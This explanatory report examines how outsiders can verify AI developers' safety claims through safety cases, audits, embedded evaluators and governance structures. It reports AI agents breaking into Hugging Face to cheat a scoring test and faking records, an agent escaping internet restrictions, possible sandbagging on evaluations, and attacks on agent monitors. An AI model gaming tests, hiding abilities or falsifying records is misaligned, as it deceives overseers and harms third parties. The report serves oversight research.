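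*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter article in *Science* by some of the same researchers, dropped the three hardware mechanisms and kept the other seven. They wanted a system in which developers can earn trust "if they are trustworthy". That condition matters because a procedure that made every company look good would produce misplaced trust. They argue that auditing helps only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has real consequences. They also recognized that a company that reports its own incidents will look worse than a competitor that keeps quiet. Until the law requires reports, they suggest that companies could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. This would help engineers learn from one another's mistakes, but the public could not use an anonymous report to judge a particular developer. Avin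 and colleagues call motives crucial to some aspects of trust, but their proposals mostly do not address them.

### What experts wanted in 2023, and what developers publish now

In spring 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build general AI should do, and 51 replied (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). Respondents rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average across the practices, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed.

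| Most agreement | Mean | Least agreement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other companies before deployment | 0.4 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoid releasing models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.8 | Let researchers from rival companies examine models | 0.7 |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.8 | Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
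| Commission outside red teams | 1.8 | Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |

Respondents supported publishing the results of internal risk assessments and outside scrutiny, unless this would reveal proprietary information or create serious risks. Notifying other companies was the only practice without majority support, with about 42% in favour.

Nearly half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and they agreed with the list more strongly than the academics did (1.54 on average, against 1.16). These results are limited evidence, because the sample was small and the median respondent spent 11 minutes on the whole survey. Schuett and colleagues say the sample probably favoured experts they already knew. It also underrepresented safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, because almost anyone can support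 testing for dangerous capabilities when nobody has specified which tests, how many or what should happen after a bad result.

Some of the practices were already common. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used red teams, and before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test it for risky behaviour. Other practices have spread since. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any of the companies had a board committee for risk, but OpenAI now has one for safety and security. The suggestion that companies should treat internal use of a model much like a public release scored only 1.0. OpenAI now says it requires a safety review before employees use a model for practical work. It also says it has paused training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which resembles another practice on the list. These examples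 come from OpenAI's own account, so they don't show how well it carries out the practices.

The clearest change is in what companies publish. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, proposed the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve frameworks. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of their models more broadly. A framework sets out what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and readers can look in the system card and risk report for evidence that it did so.

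The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. Outsiders could refute a claim that these safeguards exist, but OpenAI makes the most important judgement, which is whether they are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. This version may soon be replaced, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its rules.

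The law now influences some of these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to models the company has released, but to models it uses internally only in some cases, and then only for the risk that a model will get around human oversight. People would therefore learn less from it about an unreleased superintelligence than about a product already on sale.

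### How a safety case works

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case must explain why the test results support that conclusion, while a system card can contain dozens of results without such an explanation. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and in some of those industries regulators grant a safety certificate only if the argument satisfies them.

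Brundage and colleagues describe a common format made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose that engineers claim a lift can safely carry eight people. Their evidence is a test in which the cable held 8,000 kilograms. Their argument is that eight people will rarely weigh more than 800 kilograms, and that a cable that can hold ten times this weight when new will remain strong enough between annual inspections. They also assume that somebody will carry out the inspections. If all this is written down, a critic can attack each part separately, for example by showing that the building's owner has missed two inspections.

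With AI, the weakest part of a developer's case is often the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Engineers know how steel wears out, but a machine-learning model may behave differently in use than in tests, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A developer can collect a great deal of test evidence and still have no well-established reason to think it applies outside the tests.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar difficulty in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026. It said companies should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for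 aviation or nuclear power. The documentation would still come much earlier than a system card, which appears when the model is finished. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The reviewers it names are OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and board committee, whereas the nuclear industry has an independent regulator. Some statements in the post are still specific enough to check. OpenAI says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it has cut off the computers it uses for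 this from the internet. A single network log showing a connection would disprove the claim that they are cut off. In September, OpenAI had paused training after an AI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. But outsiders do not have the logs, and they learned of this failure because OpenAI told them.

### Working through one claim

Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold for biological danger, which a model crosses if it would substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a known, deadly pathogen. In the system card for a new model, the developer states that the model is "below our threshold for dangerous biological capability". The table lists what the developer would have to show to support this claim.

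| What the developer must show | What an outsider can see | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is in the right place | Its wording in the framework | How staff interpret "substantially" |
| The tests resemble the real task | A general description of the tests | The exact questions and how staff marked the answers |
| Testers brought out everything the model could do | Whether the card mentions extra tools, repeated attempts and the removal of safeguards | How hard and how skilfully the testers tried |
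| The model did not deliberately underperform | Any analysis of its reasoning that the company publishes | The full records of what it wrote during the tests |
| The result is clearly below the threshold | Summary scores, perhaps with margins of error | The individual results |
| The company tested the same model that it released | The name and version on the card | That nobody changed the model after the tests |
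| The company took all the relevant results into account | The conclusion and the results in the card | Whether there were other tests, or staff who disagreed |

Customers cannot easily repeat the tests. The public version of a model may refuse dangerous biology questions, so customers cannot tell whether it has the knowledge to answer them. The developer's staff can test a version without the safeguards that cause these refusals. They also have good reason to keep some details of the tests secret, because a full set of questions and answers could help someone make a weapon. An independent auditor with confidential access could examine much of the information in the right-hand column without publishing it.

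Deliberate underperformance is hard to rule out even with full access, because a capable model might recognise a test and hide its ability. OpenAI looks for signs of bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, and considers a model easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat there. Finding no such signs is therefore reassuring only if the model would have written down a plan to underperform.

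The statistics can mislead too. Suppose a developer recruits 40 volunteers with basic scientific training, gives half of them access to the model, and asks all of them to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of the dangerous one. Five of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 without it, so the model seems to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points. With so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +35 points. The developer could truthfully report in its system card that the study found no statistically significant effect. But if its threshold for substantial help is an increase of 20 points, the study has not shown that the model is below it. Readers would need the numbers in each group to notice this, and the card might give only the conclusion.

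Outsiders can disprove the claim more easily than they can prove it. One researcher who got the public model to guide a novice through the whole process would show that the claim was false. Even if a hundred researchers tried and failed, the model might still be dangerous in the hands of someone with more time or a better method. A bounty is useful because it pays people to look for a single success that would disprove the claim.

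### What a developer can leave out

Everything so far depends on claims the developer has chosen to make. Suppose a 200-page system card accurately reports 40 tests. The company also began a week-long test that gave the model a full set of laboratory software, but staff abandoned it when the early results looked bad. An outsider could check every sentence in the card without discovering the abandoned test. The card's length makes the problem worse, because a reader who has worked through 40 tests may assume the company was thorough.

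Companies have a motive for such omissions. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers tend to report good outcomes and keep quiet about incidents, which gives the public a distorted view of the risks. Outside testers may not solve the problem. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that developers who choose their own red teams may control the safety evaluation or narrow what it looks for. For example, a company could hire specialists in computer security but no biologists, and so leave biological risks untested.

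A safety case sets out the whole argument in writing, which makes it easier to spot claims that lack evidence. In the biological example, a reader could notice that nothing supported the claim that the model had not deliberately underperformed. But the developer also decides which claims the argument needs, and if it never mentions deliberate underperformance, readers won't see from the safety case that evidence about it is missing.

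The obvious remedy is for someone else to write the list of tests in advance and require the developer to report every result, including those from tests it abandoned. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Mowshowitz writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A shared list would make it harder for one company to drop an inconvenient test unnoticed. It would do less to stop all three from leaving out a test they would rather avoid, unless outsiders could add to the list.

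## Independent audits and embedded evaluators

Even with a common list of tests, each company would still run and mark the tests itself and write up the results. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 work on verifiable claims, has since joined a larger group in proposing that outsiders go into the companies and check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would presumably get more work if audits became normal. Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate about the Statement, is also an author, though not every author endorses every claim.

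### Why publishing more is not enough

A developer has good reason to keep details of its defences secret, as well as its biological tests. A description of the defences could help a thief get past them, and most readers could not interpret such material anyway. Brundage and colleagues add that other industries have had poor results from letting companies check their own work.

They expect public information to become less useful over time. A developer might keep its most dangerous model for its own staff, so no customer could test it. Several models working together may reach an answer in ways that nobody can reconstruct from the answer.

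Investors similarly cannot go through a company's invoices and bank records, so an accountant does this in confidence and publishes an opinion on the accounts. Brundage and colleagues want a comparable system for AI, in which private auditors do the work under government oversight. They doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want any one institution to control the oversight of AI.

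### How an audit would work

An audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would not cover broad economic change, so it would do little for signatories of the Statement who worry mainly about jobs.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A public chatbot may have strong safeguards while engineers use a more powerful version with fewer. The company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still help if a program splits the task into many small ones. A secure website offers little protection if thieves can copy the model from the computers that trained it. Auditors would therefore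 examine computing hardware and how managers make decisions, as well as the models.

For this work, auditors need documents, interviews with staff, and versions of the model without its safeguards. They could work on the company's premises and devices under confidentiality agreements, much as "clean teams" review a rival's trade secrets before a merger. Companies have some reason to be cautious, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

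Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of the danger when financial auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. They would forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, keep auditing apart from consulting, and bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit. An auditor might still go easy on a client to be hired again. A common benchmark in other fields is that a client threatens a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would have few clients, and even six paying equally would each provide nearly 17% of its income. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid this dependence.

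METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it free access to their models. It raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Refusing payment for evaluations removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access.

A shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. An audit might need biologists, computer-security specialists and people who understand how a company makes decisions. Many experts on frontier AI also own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for its parts. Recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work but not lead the audit. This arrangement could probably support a few audits a year. For now, the same small groups repeatedly do the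 reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so anything METR tends to overlook may be missing from the reviews of all four companies.

An auditor should settle the questions and criteria before seeing the results, and record enough for another auditor to repeat the work. The auditor must also be free to choose the tests and to widen the inquiry after finding something unexpected. Otherwise audits may become a formality. Financial auditors have sometimes concentrated on procedure and missed larger problems, and Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on excessive self-certification. AI audits have no agreed, detailed criteria yet. This gives auditors little to follow mechanically, but it also makes it hard for them to say that a company has failed.

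Audit conclusions can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the settings that change most often. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change, but nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

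The auditor's report would state the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. Directors, and sometimes regulators, would get the full version, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted copy. Many people will never hear of either, and those who do may misunderstand it. Accountants speak of an "expectations gap" because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there has been no fraud, when the auditor has promised much less. A company could easily turn "We found no evidence of danger in three weeks" into "independently audited" in an advertisement. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public website that lists each company's auditor and latest results. Journalists and officials would probably be its main users, so most people's impression of an audit would depend on how the news reported it.

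### The four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions warrant. A high-level audit can still reach a bad result, since an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

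| Level | What the auditor may see | What remains on trust | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already done | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power; safety cases; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
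| AAL-3, high | Every model in full; training data; any system or decision; internal messages about safety, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, samples of hardware and inspections at short notice | That there is no unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography and no wholly new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

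Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two higher levels were not yet feasible when they wrote. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A $1 million audit would take about 0.5% of the average annual amount.

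The biological claim from the last section shows what each level adds. Suppose the developer based the claim on the trial with 40 volunteers, and its system card reported 40 tests but omitted the one its staff had abandoned.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends three weeks putting its own biology questions to the model with the filters off. If nothing alarming comes up, the auditor can report that it found no evidence of dangerous capability in that time. It accepts the company's word that the trial went as described and that customers will get the same model. The auditor will not learn of the abandoned test unless somebody mentions it.

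An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor sees the results for each group of volunteers and can point out that the trial was too small to rule out a rise of 20 percentage points, the developer's own threshold. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests, looks inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance, and compares a statistical signature of the audited model with that of the released one. If the auditor picks ten entries at random from a complete log of 41, it has about one chance in four of finding the abandoned test. If the company has deleted that entry, the auditor can't find it in the log, and its best chance of learning about the test is to interview someone who worked on it.

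At AAL-3, the auditor can read staff messages about safety and account for the company's computing power. The abandoned test would have left traces in both, so the company would have to falsify several sets of records to hide it. A company determined enough to tamper with the monitoring might still hide it. AAL-4 is meant to catch even that company, through several independently chosen teams, surprise inspections, checks on the chips and rewards for whistleblowers.

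But even AAL-4 would not make the trial larger. If 40 volunteers were too few, or if nobody knew how to tell whether a model was deliberately underperforming, the auditor could confirm that the developer had honestly reported everything it knew and still not know whether the model was dangerous. Higher levels mainly address dishonesty and carelessness, but ignorance might be the greater problem when the model is a superintelligence.

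The top level, AAL-4, also matters for the international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, because rival governments would each assume that the other might cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AAL-4 to verify cooperation between the United States and China, but it is not yet available, so for now the two governments would have to sign an agreement without it.

### What outside testers have done

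Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's defences, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

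Outside evaluators often have to work quickly. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, and that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. Even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks.

METR has also reviewed companies' own reasoning about risk. For its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, published in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. In a later, much less favourable review, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The company had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR thought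 the survey was too small and too loosely framed to show much about the overall risk. METR staff have also spent three weeks at Anthropic and three weeks at OpenAI attacking the systems that monitor AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities both times, but METR had no power to make either company act on the findings.

The companies have had considerable power over what METR could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish the post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers could not tell whether an unfavourable sentence had been removed.

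### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed example of outside access followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

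This showed them things that nobody could have learned from the finished product. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

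The investigators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions about the data, and again to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. On the last visit they found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some joint project, was an agent's name, a mistake they would have published if the investigation had ended sooner.

A small part of the agents' communication was missing from the data, and the investigators never learned why many agents stopped early on 12 July. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully faked parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

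OpenAI also limited the inquiry's scope, excluding earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. METR could therefore describe what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI had responded well, which matters more for deciding whether to trust the company.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general account of the terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting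 choices, though it stood by its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has continuing access inside an AI developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to bring such evaluators into his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Financial auditors face similar limits on selling other services to their clients, also to protect their independence.

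Its agreement with METR is stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. It may insist on narrow redactions, but METR can challenge them publicly without revealing the redacted information. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

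OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of the company's account of the assessors' work. The table lists OpenAI's agreements with the assessors alongside two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with access close to an employee's | Cannot see the models' design |
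| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | A narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | OpenAI decides which staff it may speak to freely |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples and monitoring records from that run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
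| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and test results | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, and in some respects goes further. It falls short of AAL-3, under which evaluators could examine everything relevant. OpenAI's agreements are harder to grade because each covers only part of the company. Thezvi points out that none of them provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. This is a serious omission for anyone judging the company's integrity.

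Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts how it can talk to staff and what it can publish. If an OpenAI scientist whom the company has not approved in advance wants to tell Apollo about an abandoned test, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may publish what it hears only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that something was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

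The scientist might keep quiet anyway. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make employees less willing to talk, and an auditor at AAL-2 relies heavily on interviews.

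Critics also noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the research team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, since trade secrets and evidence of danger are often in the same documents. But Anthropic, which has similar secrets to protect, had accepted broader terms a month earlier.

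Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison describes the evaluators' access well but their authority poorly, because a bank does not choose its regulator and cannot ask the inspectors to leave after a critical report.

### What the law adds

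The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, gives evaluators no such authority. It is voluntary and encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company that ignored it might be embarrassed, but one that hired a friendly evaluator for a narrow task could claim to have complied. The accord has still had some influence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under the accord.

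Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and developers cannot withdraw from it as they could from the accord. How much such a law achieves depends on the access it guarantees and who may act as auditor. If a law required only an annual report by an outsider, an AAL-1 audit might satisfy it, and the auditor would still take most of the company's statements on trust.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let developers have their models certified by state-approved private bodies, and certification would help protect them against lawsuits over harm. That gives developers a reason to take part, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, as introduced in California the same year, set up a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. It concerned the quality of auditors and would not by itself have made any developer hire one.

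The law requires companies listed in the United States to have their finances audited, and it also provides for supervision of the auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Financial audits still have conflicts of interest, so a law requiring AI audits would not guarantee good ones, but it would let auditors publish harsh findings without worrying about being invited back.

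## Promises, incidents and company ratings

Someone deciding whether to depend on a developer can look at what it promised, whether it kept its word, and what it did when something went wrong. This record covers years, including times when nobody outside was looking and times when a promise had become hard to keep. An audit covers a limited period, and the company knows that the auditors are there.

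### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it cannot break it or would lose something by breaking it. For example, a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit if the tenant wrecks the flat, so the landlord needs to know less about the tenant's character. But the deposit protects the landlord only if the sum is large enough to matter, the landlord has the right to keep it, and somebody inspects the flat.

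Most promises by AI developers fail at least one of these tests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary commitments carry no penalties and are often not monitored. A company can sign and do nothing, or do part of what it promised in a way nobody can verify. Signing may leave people worse informed if they mistake the signature for action. A broken promise can still damage a company's reputation, but only if people hear about it and care enough to act.

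Keeping a promise voluntarily is better evidence of a developer's integrity than keeping one under threat of a fine. But this evidence comes only after the promise has been kept, and people asked to approve a superintelligence project would need some assurance beforehand. It therefore matters who could make a developer keep its word.

### Who could overrule OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it set up a commercial arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept legal control. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the right to dismiss him, but the employees, many of whom were about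 to sell shares at a high price, could ruin the company by leaving.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new for-profit company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general obtained, the company's directors must consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a Foundation committee can halt the release of a model. These terms are stronger than a promise alone because a state official can hold the company to them. But the two boards had almost the same members when the restructuring took effect, so mostly the same people would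 have made the company's decisions and reviewed them for the Foundation.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit arm now is. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this legal form lets directors pursue a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects, alongside stockholders' profits. The form does little to make directors do so. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, a Delaware public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders only every other year and need not publish the report. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so people harmed by the company's products cannot bring such a suit unless they own shares.

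Anthropic therefore added a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to keep free of any financial interest in Anthropic. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but they can replace directors who refuse to do so.

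That majority may not be secure. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-edited summary of Canadian television reporting, says that one of the four directors needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. If both accounts are right, the trust can fill only three seats without the founders' agreement.

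The founders can also abolish the trust, which NPR reports would take the approval of all seven and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model for extra tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. OpenAI's employees defeated a board in 2023 without any such clause, and Anthropic's employees now have at least as much money at stake. The company went public on 19 November 2026, and The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) put its value at $2.01 trillion when trading began. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a safety delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost each of them over $1 billion on paper.

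The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any loss in its value would fall mostly on their chosen causes. A single share gives them 50.1% of the vote on general matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, which protects Anthropic from impatient investors. The prospectus warns buyers that the mission may lead the company to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, points out the drawback that shareholders who want more caution have no more power than those who want less. Founders who care about safety are free to act on it, but outsiders could do little to restrain them if they changed their minds.

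When Anthropic went public, Dario Amodei said the company would not bend to business or political pressure (Bond, 2026, *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*). He faces no penalty under the company's structure if it does.

### Employees who speak out

Directors and trustees can act only on dangers they hear about, and they often depend on employees to tell them. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat that May after journalists revealed it, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. When former employees could lose that much money by criticising a company, outsiders cannot tell whether those who stay silent are satisfied or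 afraid.

California's law on frontier AI now forbids developers from punishing staff who report the gravest risks to the authorities, if assessing or managing those risks is part of their job. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. These rules protect the people most likely to know of a danger, but would give less protection to a contractor who came across an abandoned test by chance.

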